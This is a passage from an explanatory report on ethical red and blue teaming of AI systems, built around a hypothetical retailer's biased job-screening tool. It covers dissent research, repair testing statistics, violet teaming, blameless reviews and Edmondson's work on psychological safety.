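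The real scenarios are confidential, but the researchers published an invented example about a company that uses speech recognition on customer calls. First, customer relations reports that complaints from immigrants have risen since the company began using the software. A manager then writes that the training data include no non-native speakers, and asks for solutions. Finally, a well-known AI ethics researcher posts about their migrant father's difficulty with the service, and the chief executive wants help with a public reply.

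Participants play themselves in what looks like a normal online meeting. One participant, known as the mole, has seen the script. The mole tells the researcher when the group is ready for the next message and makes up believable answers to questions about the scenario. The researcher leaves the call and watches a recording afterwards. Hanschke and colleagues told participants that the events were fictional and that the drill would not affect their performance reviews, and gave them a way to leave if they felt uncomfortable.

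| Drill | Participants | How the emergency reached them | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Six people at the large company, all technical | Three emails in one hour, with 20 minutes to discuss each | Fake emails were enough to start a lively discussion, but people were vague afterwards about what they had learned. |
| Second | Six other people at the same company, one of them non-technical | A relay of three meetings: a business colleague told managers, a manager told the data team, and the data team presented its plan to the business colleague | Having to present a plan kept the discussion focused. |
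| Third | Four people at the start-up, one of them non-technical | Two emails, and a colleague who reported a problem in person | The format also suited a much smaller company. |

All 16 participants completed a questionnaire within a week. On a seven-point scale, they gave the drills an average of 5.75 for realism, 6.2 for provoking new thoughts and 6.1 for producing a useful discussion. Many said they were more confident in their team afterwards. Some technical staff were frustrated that they could not inspect the data behind the imaginary problem. The discussions led to proposals for extra monitoring and better checks before release. They also left a dozen open questions about how to define and measure qualities such as fairness, but only three about how to help people affected by a system seek redress.

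Between 9 and 15 months later, a colleague from outside the project interviewed seven participants. Soon after its drill, one team had received a real customer request that clashed with its values. A member of that team said the drill had taught them to handle such a conflict as an organisation rather than leave the decision to one person. The same interviewee valued "a bit of safe space to experiment", because the fear of getting something wrong can paralyse people in a real emergency. Five of the seven said they now took more initiative in starting conversations about ethics. Three would have liked the discussion to continue after the drill, and some seemed unaware of the list of actions it had produced. Others wanted more people from outside the technical team to take part, since engineers tended to think alike.

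The study had 16 participants, all volunteers interested in the subject, and no comparison team, so it cannot show that the drill caused any of these changes. One interviewee said it was hard to separate the lessons of the drill from other improvements already under way. The study does show that a few fake emails and about a day's work are enough to stage a convincing emergency, and that some people could still describe what they had gained months later. It is uncertain whether a team could run the drill without a researcher, because Hanschke and colleagues wrote the material and led the workshops every time. They also expect that a drill could go very differently in a toxic or strongly hierarchical workplace, where people probably most need the practice.

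The published example is about a system already in use. To challenge a proposal, the retailer's team could date the emails a year after the planned launch.

### Assigned and genuine dissent

A devil's advocate takes less preparation. Before the meeting, the leader chooses someone, gives them the plan and time to study it, and asks them to make the best case against it. The group hears the whole case and answers it point by point before deciding. At the retailer, the advocate might argue for a shorter application form instead of an AI tool. Rotating the role keeps any one person from becoming known for always objecting.

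*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites two reviews which found that devil's advocacy and similar techniques improve group decisions. It adds that the benefit may come from the structure these techniques give a discussion rather than the dissent. Neither point establishes whether an assigned objector helps as much as someone who really disagrees.

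The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published two experiments on devil's advocates in 2001. In the first, people who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for their original view and did little to explore alternatives. The experiment left the advocate's real opinion unclear, so people might have reacted differently to an advocate they knew to be sincere. The second, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested that possibility by comparing a genuine dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to agree with the position they had to argue, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The genuine dissenter did better than all three, judged by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with.

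The most relevant result for red teams concerns advocates who believed the objections they were assigned to raise. Listeners knew these advocates were sincere, but their objections still helped less than objections from people without the role. Perhaps people who object unprompted visibly risk others' goodwill, and listeners take that risk as a sign that the objection is serious.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports similar results from 201 employees and managers at companies and public organisations, who worked in groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for facts that support the option they already prefer, so the researchers looked at what further information each group sought.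 Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, and people's confidence in their choice helped to explain the difference.

Seeking balanced information is only a means to a good decision, so Schulz-Hardt joined Brodbeck and others in an experiment that had a correct answer. They used a hidden profile, a puzzle in which each member of a group holds part of the information and the best choice looks poor until the members combine what they know. Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot:

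| Candidate | What each member saw | What the group knew altogether |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |
| C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |

Candidate C is clearly the best, but most people who see only their own share of the information prefer one of the others. The facts that reveal an ethical risk can be scattered around a company in much the same way. At the retailer, an engineer may know that the tool learned from years when the company hired few mothers, while a recruiter knows that nobody opens rejected applications. Each fact might seem tolerable to the person who knows it.

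When all three members began with the same wrong favourite, only 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose C, the right candidate. When members disagreed but all of them were wrong, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C. When members disagreed and one already preferred C, 26 of 42 groups (62%) chose C. Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups without. In one group that agreed from the start, members told each other whom they preferred and chose that candidate without mentioning any of the information.

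A single dissenter was enough, since groups in which one person disagreed with the other two solved the puzzle about as often as groups in which all three disagreed (44% and 43%). The benefit of dissenters who were wrong is less certain, because the difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance. An earlier hidden-profile experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit, though Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues consider their own test sounder. All these puzzles had a right answer that became clear once people shared what they knew, whereas the retailer's staff could pool every fact about the tool and still disagree about whether using it was fair.

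*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found more support for using a devil's advocate. It studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. The tendency weakened in groups whose members had disagreed at the start and which also used a devil's advocate. The role may have sustained a disagreement that would otherwise have faded as the group settled on a decision. On this evidence, adding a devil's advocate can help a group that already contains real doubters, but the role is a poor substitute for them.

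### Language models as dissenters

Disagreeing with a group can hurt a person's career, so researchers have begun to give the dissenter's role to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring an academic. In two thirds of the groups, a model followed the text chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or, when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast, argue for another candidate. The model was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of the groups with the model and 32.6% of those without.

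The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much the devil's advocate contributed, because most participants also received summaries. Some of the improvement may also reflect greater agreement more than better judgment, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. A larger experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), was less encouraging. In it, 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, some with a human facilitator and some with an older model, GPT-4o. Facilitation got people to share more information but made no significant difference to the final decision.

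Most workplaces give some members power over others, but neither experiment did. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, assigned 96 people to groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who held a different view. In one version, a language model regularly posted its own counterarguments. The atmosphere became more flexible, and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send the model a private message, which the model reworded and posted as its own. Juniors took part more, but felt less psychologically safe and less satisfied than before.

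A second paper on the experiment, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), offers an explanation. The seniors gave little weight to messages they believed came from an AI, so juniors watched the group ignore their own opinions. Hiding who had objected protected the junior from blame, but it also removed the evidence that a colleague was worried. Nemeth's sincere advocates may have faced a similar problem, because their listeners also had a reason to treat the objection as part of the procedure.

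A model may still help by making a human dissenter feel less alone. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate, and one junior participant was relieved to find that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But the juniors' psychological safety rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. Another participant came to ignore the model as the discussion went on.

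### Finding red teamers who already disagree

Red team members are told to object, so their colleagues can dismiss their objections as part of the job, as people may have done with Nemeth's devil's advocates. Having red teamers say they believe their objections may not help much, since the advocate known to be sincere also did worse than a genuine dissenter. A company would do better to look for people who doubted the plan before anyone gave them a role. The retailer could ask 20 employees to write down privately, before any meeting, whether it should buy the screening tool and what worries them most, then invite the doubters to join the red team. This works only if employees trust the company enough to answer honestly, and those with the most serious doubts may trust it least.

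If the pilot experiment's results hold more widely, one real doubter in a small group may be enough, even if that person is wrong. For example, a red teamer may wrongly suspect that the tool penalises people with foreign degrees, but checking could lead the team to notice how it treats gaps in employment. Managers who judge red teamers only by how many of their objections prove correct would discourage them from raising such doubts. The experiment also suggests opening the meeting by having everyone share what they know about the tool that others may not, before anyone says whether they would buy it. Otherwise the group may only trade opinions.

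Unlike the advocates in these experiments, a red team can also collect outside evidence. Before the retailer has a tool to test, its red team can interview people whom similar software has rejected, or ask another company how often its recruiters overrule such a tool. Interviews with ten applicants who never learned why they were turned down would be harder for colleagues to dismiss than an objection from someone whose job is to object.

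## How a blue team responds to an ethical finding

Red teaming only measures how safe a product is, as CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its report on an AI testing workshop. Making the product safer depends on what the blue team does with the findings. The team follows much the same steps as in security, from reproducing the result to accepting whatever risk remains, but each step is harder for ethical findings.

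At the retailer, the blue team is the engineer who installed the screening tool, a recruiter, and a contact at the company that developed it. The red team has told them that the tool passed 30% of qualified men and 21% of qualified women.

### Reproducing and rating the finding

The blue team starts by running the red team's 400 applications through the same version of the tool with the same settings. A different result would mean someone had changed the tool or that it scores the same application inconsistently. If the result is the same, the team tries new applications to learn whether the gap extends beyond those 400. Failing to find the gap again would not rule out a problem with the tool, since a test of this size can easily miss it. Security teams rarely face this difficulty because repeating a break-in usually either works or fails.

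The blue team then rates the finding. NIST's *Manage*, part of a guide to AI risk that the agency is now revising, suggests ranking risks by their impact, their likelihood and the resources available to deal with them. The number of people affected is the easier part to estimate. If 20,000 qualified women apply in a year, about 1,800 of them lose a chance because of the gap, though the red team's wide interval means the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 3,500.

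People will disagree more about how bad the harm is. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that traditional security testing is mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. A company can roughly price that harm. Here, most of the loss falls on applicants. The head of recruitment might call a missed interview minor because other shops are hiring. A woman who has spent a year looking for work after caring for her children might call it severe, especially if those other shops use the same tool. A lawyer might instead rate the chance of a discrimination claim.

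Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way to assess AI risks, warns that numerical severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary or inconsistent, and uses ordered categories instead. Categories avoid false precision, but someone still has to decide whose ordering to use. The blue team could record each person's rating and reason, so that the decision-maker can see that the people closest to the harm rated it highest.

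Few companies can fix everything, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that companies need not address every risk a red team identifies. NIST gives priority to physical safety, legal liability, compliance with regulations, and harm to individuals, groups or society. Blue teams still have a lot of discretion in applying that list. If managers assess a blue team by the number of findings it closes, it will be tempted to fix the tool's formatting errors before the gap between men and women.

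### Naming an owner and a deadline

When a tester breaks into a server, the person who runs the server is usually responsible for fixing it. The gap in pass rates, by contrast, might come from the developer's training data, the retailer's cut-off score or both, and it does more damage because recruiters never open rejected applications. The developer, the engineer and the recruiters could each reasonably say that the main problem lies elsewhere. The retailer therefore needs to put one person in charge of the response, with the authority to spend money and switch the tool off. The head of recruitment has that authority but also wants the savings, so someone outside the department should be able to challenge the decision.

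The deadline needs a consequence, or the tool will go on rejecting people while the company discusses the problem. The retailer could decide to switch the tool off on 1 March unless a repair has passed its test, and to have recruiters read every rejected application from someone with a career break until then. NIST lists circumstances in which switching a system off may be necessary, including when an adequate repair is beyond the organisation's capacity. That could easily happen here, because the retailer cannot retrain a model that belongs to another company.

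Other employers may be using the same tool, so the retailer should report its finding to the developer and ask it to warn its other customers. The developer has a commercial reason not to warn them. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let people extract training data from AI models. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Computer security has formal procedures for telling everyone affected by a flaw, and Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt them.

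### Choosing a mitigation

The EU's AI Act sets an order for addressing risks in high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, developers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. These duties do not apply yet, but the order is sensible because recruiters can ignore a warning much more easily than a change to the tool.

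The retailer has five main options:

| Option | What the retailer would do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Lower the cut-off score for everyone | Recruiters would read about twice as many applications just to raise the ratio to 0.80. |
| Remove an input | Hide employment dates from the tool | The tool would lose any useful information in the dates, and might infer career breaks from other details. |
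| Add human review | Have recruiters read the applications that the tool rejects | Reading 150,000 rejected applications a year for two minutes each would take 5,000 hours. |
| Restrict the use | Let the tool decide which applications recruiters read first, but not reject anyone | The retailer would lose most of the savings, and busy recruiters might never reach the bottom of the pile. |
| Stop | Go back to having people read everything | The retailer would lose all the savings and the money it had spent. Recruiters have biases of their own. |

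The first option shows that a repair can meet a standard and still widen the gap it was meant to close. Suppose, as before, that men's and women's scores follow bell curves whose averages are 0.28 standard deviations apart. To reach a ratio of 0.80, the retailer would have to lower the cut-off until about 56% of the men and 45% of the women passed. More women would pass, but the gap between the two rates would grow from 9 points to about 11. Separate cut-offs for men and women would close the gap, but in the United States the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to set different cut-offs by sex on employment tests.

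Removing an input looks cheaper, but it can shift the harm to another group. Without employment dates, the tool might give more weight to the number of jobs someone has held and start to mark down younger applicants. Experiments on language models suggest that side effects of this kind are common. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four methods of reducing bias on ten small models, aiming each time at a single kind of bias: gender, race, religion or profession. They scored the models before and after on all four kinds, using the formula

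score = *C* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50,

where *C* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A fair and coherent model would score 100, with *C* at 100 and *S* at 50.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments, and scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks. Some of these scores probably fell because the models became less coherent, not more biased. If a repair cut the bias measure *S* from 60 to 55 but also cut the coherence measure *C* from 90 to 75, the score would fall from 72 to 67.5 even though the model had become less biased. The models were also small, and critics dispute how well the test sentences measure harmful bias. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often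 repairs to a hiring tool would backfire, but they are a good reason to check.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* that average results can hide the damage done by a bias fix. They trained three models to avoid gender bias, using questions such as which of two preschool teachers, a man and a woman, is the good one. When a question gave no relevant information, the right answer was that nobody could tell. After training, the models did better overall on most of the nine characteristics tested. But on questions without enough information, all three did worse on physical appearance, and there were also declines for sexual orientation and disability. Paraschou and colleagues cite an earlier study of more conventional machine learning, which may be closer to the retailer's tool. In that study, improving fairness for one characteristic reduced it for others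 in 57.5% of scenarios on average.

The retailer should therefore compare results by age, disability and ethnicity as well as sex. It may not have the data, since many applicants reasonably prefer not to tell an employer about a disability.

Some faults have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have known for more than a decade how to fool image-recognition systems with slightly altered pictures, but have made little progress in preventing it. Security teams deal with such flaws by adding layers of defence, which make attacks harder. These layers don't help a job applicant whom the tool rejects in normal use, because there is no attacker to deter.

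The right response may then be to restrict the tool or drop it. NIST recommends asking whether a system should go ahead and considering non-AI alternatives, such as the retailer's shorter application form. A blue team is poorly placed to suggest this because its members know how to repair the tool, their jobs may depend on it, and some managers want the blue team to win. Someone outside the team should estimate the cost of stopping so the decision-maker can compare it with other options.

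### Testing the repair

The blue team hides employment dates from the tool and tests it on new applications from 200 men and 200 women. This time 58 men (29%) and 54 women (27%) pass. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's has risen from 0.70 to 0.93, and the head of recruitment would like to close the finding.

The standard error of the new 2-point gap is

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 200 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 200) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

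The 95% interval therefore runs from about −7 to +11 points. It includes both zero and 9, so the tool may now treat men and women equally, or the old 9-point gap may remain. The interval for the ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.28, so the team also cannot rule out a violation of its own 0.80 standard.

A larger test would help, and its size depends on what the team wants to show. To rule out a 9-point gap when the true gap is 2 points, the team has to distinguish values 7 points apart. For an 80% chance of doing so with a 95% interval, the number of applications from each group is

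*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.29 × 0.71 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.07² ≈ 645.

Similar calculations give the other figures in this table, all of which assume that the true pass rates are 29% and 27%:

| What the team wants to show | Applications needed from each group |
|---|---|
| The gap is now smaller than 9 points | About 645 |
| The ratio is above 0.80 | About 1,760 |
| The remaining 2-point gap is not due to chance | About 7,900 |

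The second row matters most, because the red team chose 0.80 as its standard before it began. Article 9 would also require developers to test against measures and thresholds set beforehand. A large retailer could probably collect 1,760 applications from each group for its most common jobs, although someone would have to check that every applicant met the written requirements. It could not collect enough for a job that attracts 50 applicants a year.

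The team can also run the same applications through the old version of the tool to check whether the repair caused the improvement. CSET similarly suggests testing safeguards by comparing a model that has them with one that does not. If the old version also passed 27% of the women in the new sample, the improvement came from the choice of applications, not the repair. The applications should be new, because a team that adjusts the tool until it handles the original 400 well may have fixed it only for those 400.

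Developers' own accounts of repeated testing often leave out the details needed to judge a repair. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan, describes work at Salesforce, at least some of it from 2024. The company offered employees a cash prize for finding problems in an AI tool that helps developers write code. Some employees explored whether the tool might factor in customers' gender when it wrote code to predict their purchases. The responsible AI team then wrote its own test prompts on broad themes such as fairness and privacy, worked with the product's developers to define criteria for the tool, and tested again. After the company added new safeguards, problematic outputs from adversarial prompts fell by 90%.

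This is a useful example of red and blue teams going through several rounds together. But Cha and colleagues do not report the number of prompts, whether the final test used new ones, or whether the safeguards made the tool refuse more legitimate requests. The 90% also applies only to prompts designed to cause trouble, and a developer could get code that discriminates by gender after an ordinary request.

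Even a good retest shows only how the tool behaved on the day of the test. CSET calls red-teaming results a snapshot and recommends repeating the exercise regularly. The retailer should test again whenever the developer updates the model or the retailer starts advertising a different kind of job.

### Accepting the remaining risk

No test will bring the risk to zero, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains. Article 9 requires that this risk be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment. If the head of recruitment does, they would accept a risk on behalf of applicants who do not know about it.

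NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Transferring usually means buying insurance or making another company liable. That could protect the retailer from the cost of a lawsuit, but qualified women would still miss out on interviews. Transferring an ethical risk in a way that protects only the company therefore amounts to accepting it.

A named person should therefore sign a statement of which risk they are accepting, why, and until when. The retailer's head of recruitment might accept until 30 June the risk that the gap is still as large as 11 points. The conditions could be that recruiters read a random one in 20 rejected applications and that the team finishes the larger test by then. The retailer should also tell applicants that software screens their applications and how to ask for a person to review them.

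The US government has a similar arrangement for its own use of AI. Federal agencies must follow minimum safeguards for AI that significantly affects people, or stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must publish the waiver, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Publishing the waiver lets outsiders object to it, which they can't do when a signed statement stays in an internal file. Signing can also become a habit, particularly for a manager with dozens of such statements to sign.

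### Purple and violet teaming

The retailer's red and blue teams could do much of this work together, which is called purple teaming. For example, a red teamer and the engineer might add a two-year career break to an application and see the score fall. If the score stays low after they hide the employment dates, they might keep testing and find that the tool is comparing the applicant's graduation year with the number of jobs listed.

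Security practice already expects some cooperation. Sinha and colleagues describe a division of duties in which the red team demonstrates a flaw and makes a fair case for how much it matters, and the organisation then works with the red team to fix it. Majumdar and colleagues also want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team throughout a system's life.

The main argument for keeping the teams separate is that people who help to design a repair want it to succeed and know which tests it will pass. With an ethical finding, red teamers who have spent a month improving the screening tool are also unlikely to conclude that the retailer should not use it. A reasonable compromise is for the teams to work together on the cause and the repair, while someone uninvolved in that work designs the retest and keeps the test applications secret. A small company might have to ask an outsider to do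 this.

Violet teaming combines searching for harms with building remedies. Aviv Ovadya defined it in *Wired* in 2023, in a passage quoted on slides from the US National Academies. In Ovadya's version, a team looks for ways a system could harm an institution or a public good, then supports people who use the same system to build defences. At the retailer, that might mean using the model to search rejected applications for qualified people with unusual careers. Titus and Russell (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, put more emphasis on considering social benefit from the start of the design process.

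*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI for detecting disease outbreaks. Experts worked in groups of four or five, which the organisers tried to balance between science, technology, policy and security. The workshop had three sessions of about an hour each. In the first, every group proposed an AI capability that would help the US Department of Defense monitor samples for dangerous microbes. In the second, the groups played attackers who wanted to misuse that capability, and in the third, they played government managers who had to introduce it safely.

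When playing the attackers, the groups found that the AI would make a biological attack more complicated to plan, contrary to a common fear. They thought it more realistic that someone would tamper with the system to produce false alarms and distract from a real attack. One group worried that a hacker could make the system display a false laboratory result, and proposed phoning the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. In another case, policy experts pointed out that a promising proposal required legal powers the agency in the scenario did not have.

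Batalis and colleagues also observed that people discussed the dangers more candidly because they knew from the start that a session on remedies would follow. This is plausible, since it is easier to criticise a colleague's idea when everyone will soon be helping to improve it. But the evidence is thin, consisting of the organisers' own observations of one workshop about a hypothetical technology, with no comparison group.

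The format may also make it harder to reject a technology. Batalis and colleagues see an advantage in starting with the benefits, because it encouraged groups to solve problems instead of dismissing the idea. They recommend violet teaming where there is clear demand for a technology regardless of its risks. The format therefore suits outbreak detection better than the screening tool, whose value is itself in dispute. A retailer that copied the three sessions would probably improve its tool without discussing whether to have one. It could add a fourth session to ask whether the remedies are good enough or whether it should abandon the tool.

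### Reviewing the error without blame

Repairing the tool does not explain how the retailer came to use a faulty tool in the first place. Many software companies try to answer such questions through a blameless review, in which a group studies how an error arose without looking for someone to punish. The practice has roots in aviation and health care, where safety depends on people reporting mistakes they could have hidden.

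Suppose the retailer's review finds that the developer trained the model on ten years of hiring decisions, and that the retailer's buyer asked how accurate the model was but not which applicants those decisions had favoured. The engineer then admits noticing that the model gave low scores to people with career breaks, and assuming that the recruiters wanted this. The person leading the review asks why that assumption seemed reasonable and learns that engineers had no contact with recruiters, which the company can fix. An engineer who expected a reprimand might have kept quiet, and the company would not have known that anyone had seen a warning sign.

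Critics object that such a review can leave nobody accountable, because if everyone contributed a little, the report may conclude that the process failed. That may be tolerable after an hour-long website outage, but women who lost the chance of a job have a stronger claim to hear from someone who takes responsibility. The method can also understate senior staff's responsibility, because the report may give an engineer's wrong assumption the same weight as a director's decision to launch despite a warning.

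One answer is to treat errors and decisions differently. The engineer misunderstood the scores, and punishing that would mainly teach other engineers to hide what they notice. A head of recruitment who signed for the remaining risk and then ignored the expiry date made a choice, and the signature shows who made it. The retailer can keep the review blameless and hold that manager to account separately. The distinction is less clear for an engineer who recognised the problem and said nothing for fear of the consequences. Managers usually decide such cases after they know how much harm resulted, which makes almost any silence look worse. The retailer could reduce this problem by stating before the review what it does not cover, such as deliberate concealment, and by having someone outside the department judge doubtful cases.

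The law limits what the retailer can promise the engineer. NIST recommends that organisations analyse the root causes after switching a system off, and that they preserve material for regulatory and legal review. Both recommendations are sensible, but they conflict. The retailer can promise not to punish an honest mistake, but a rejected applicant's lawyer may still read the notes.

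## Psychological safety: definition, measurement and effects

The retailer can promise its engineer a blameless review, but the engineer will also remember what happened to the last colleague who admitted a mistake. Psychological safety concerns what people expect to happen when they speak up. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, gave the concept its usual definition in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), calling it "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Someone who reports an error or asks for help may look incompetent to people who may later decide on their promotions, pay rises or assignments. In a team with high psychological safety, members are confident that nobody will embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. They mostly take this belief for granted and seldom discuss it.

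The definition applies to a team, and teams in the same organisation can differ widely. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson describes psychological safety as "very much a local phenomenon" that depends on who runs a group of perhaps four to 20 people. A company-wide average could therefore be high while the one team that knows about a problem is afraid to mention it.

### The scale and the team score

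Edmondson's questionnaire has seven statements, which team members rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). One is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Three describe an unsafe team, such as "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help." The researcher reverses the answers to those three by subtracting them from 8, so that a higher number always means more safety. The table paraphrases the statements and shows invented answers for the retailer's engineer.

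| Statement | Engineer's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The team often holds mistakes against people (reversed) | 3 | 5 |
| Members can raise problems and difficult issues | 6 | 6 |
| People sometimes reject others for being different (reversed) | 2 | 6 |
| It is safe to take a risk | 4 | 4 |
| It is hard to ask colleagues for help (reversed) | 2 | 6 |
| Nobody would deliberately undermine my efforts | 6 | 6 |
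| The team values and uses my particular skills | 5 | 5 |

The points add up to 38, and dividing by seven gives the engineer a score of 5.4. The team's score is the average of its members' scores. If the recruiter on the blue team scores 5.9 and the contact at the tool's developer scores 3.4, the team scores 4.9, slightly below the average of 5.25 in Edmondson's study. But two members feel fairly safe and one does not, so this team has no shared belief to measure.

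Researchers therefore check that members of the same team give similar answers before averaging them. In Edmondson's data, differences between teams accounted for about 39% of the variation in individual scores. They accounted for 3% of the variation in internal motivation, which there is no reason to expect teammates to share.

The 39% also shows how far to trust the score of a small team. If it holds elsewhere, the reliability of a team score based on *n* people is

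reliability = 0.39*n* / (1 + 0.39(*n* − 1)),

where 1 would mean that differences between team scores reflected only real differences between teams. Eight people give a reliability of about 0.84, but three people give only 0.66. In a team of three, people may also suspect that the manager can guess who gave which answer. Members who feel unsafe then have a good reason to give reassuring answers. A company with small red and blue teams would probably learn more from private conversations with someone outside the reporting line.

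The statements refer to "this team", which limits their use in red teaming. The engineer may feel safe with colleagues on the blue team and still be afraid to tell the red team anything, because its report goes to the head of recruitment. The retailer would have to ask about that fear separately.

### Why better hospital units recorded more errors

The idea developed from a result that at first looked wrong. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leaders and relationships to make fewer drug errors. Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units. Errors that harmed patients, or could have, ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per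 thousand patient days, and the better-led units had higher rates.

Across the eight units, the error rate correlated strongly with both the staff's rating of their nurse manager's coaching and the quality of relationships in the unit, at 0.74 in each case. A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship.

Edmondson's preferred explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to report mistakes, rather than that good managers caused more of them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports only 20%. The records will show 16 errors in the first unit and six in the second, so the second will look safer even though it made more errors.

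A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. According to Harvard Magazine, nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse there who had made an error recalled, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes.

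Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. Errors known only because someone had volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. The correlation was 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, where investigators could find them without anyone reporting them. One would expect this pattern if the units differed mainly in candour, but with only eight units, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. A direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant either.

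Edmondson concedes that the study could not distinguish the number of errors people made from the number detected. Well-led units may have made fewer errors, more, or the same number. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a count of reported errors is a poor measure of safety when units differ in how willing people are to report them.

### What a rising count of findings means

The number of risks a red team reports has the same weakness as the hospital's error counts, because it depends both on how many risks exist and on how many of them people are willing to reveal. A manager who sees the number rise may conclude that the product is getting worse or that the blue team is failing, when staff may just have become more willing to report risks.

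The hospital study suggests a way to investigate. Suppose the retailer's red team reports ten findings between January and June, six from its own tests and four from things staff told it. From July to December, it puts the same effort into the same kinds of test and reports 17 findings, six from tests and 11 from staff. Testing found no more problems than before, so the extra findings probably reflect greater openness rather than a worse tool. If the tests had produced 13 findings and staff had still volunteered four, the more likely explanation would be that the tool had become worse.

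The comparison works only if the red team records how it first learned of each risk. If an engineer reports a risk and a test then confirms it, the team should count it as a staff finding. The team should also check whether the new findings matter, since people will submit trivial ones if managers start to reward them for the number of findings.

A low count of reported problems deserves the same scrutiny. Edmondson points out that the teams most in need of improvement may be the least likely to reveal their errors. If the red team hears nothing from one department all year, it could interview people there and run a few extra tests before concluding that the department has no problems.

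### The evidence from work teams

In a 1999 study, Edmondson tested the idea more directly at a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Questionnaires were completed by 427 people in 51 teams, from production crews to management groups. Managers outside each team who used its work rated the team's performance and how much it engaged in what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions.

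Teams that felt safer reported more learning behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80. The same people rated both safety and learning in the same survey, so someone in a good mood could have rated both highly. When the outside managers rated learning, the correlation was lower but still substantial, at 0.60. The correlation between safety and the managers' ratings of performance was 0.47.

Edmondson argues that psychological safety improves performance indirectly, by making people willing to learn. Her data fit this account. When she used safety and learning behaviour together to predict the managers' ratings of performance, learning behaviour still predicted them but safety no longer did.

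Interviews illustrated how teams with different scores could behave. On a team that stained furniture, a member recalled that people used to respond to a complaint about drips by looking for something the complainer had done wrong. Now they said thanks and removed the drips. When the team was unsure about a part, it asked colleagues from outside the team whether they saw a problem, without telling them what the worry was, which is a small red-team exercise. On a team that produced brochures, a member said that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". That team scored 3.9 for psychological safety, while two other teams in the company that did the same kind of work scored 5.0 and 5.9, and both reported more learning behaviour.

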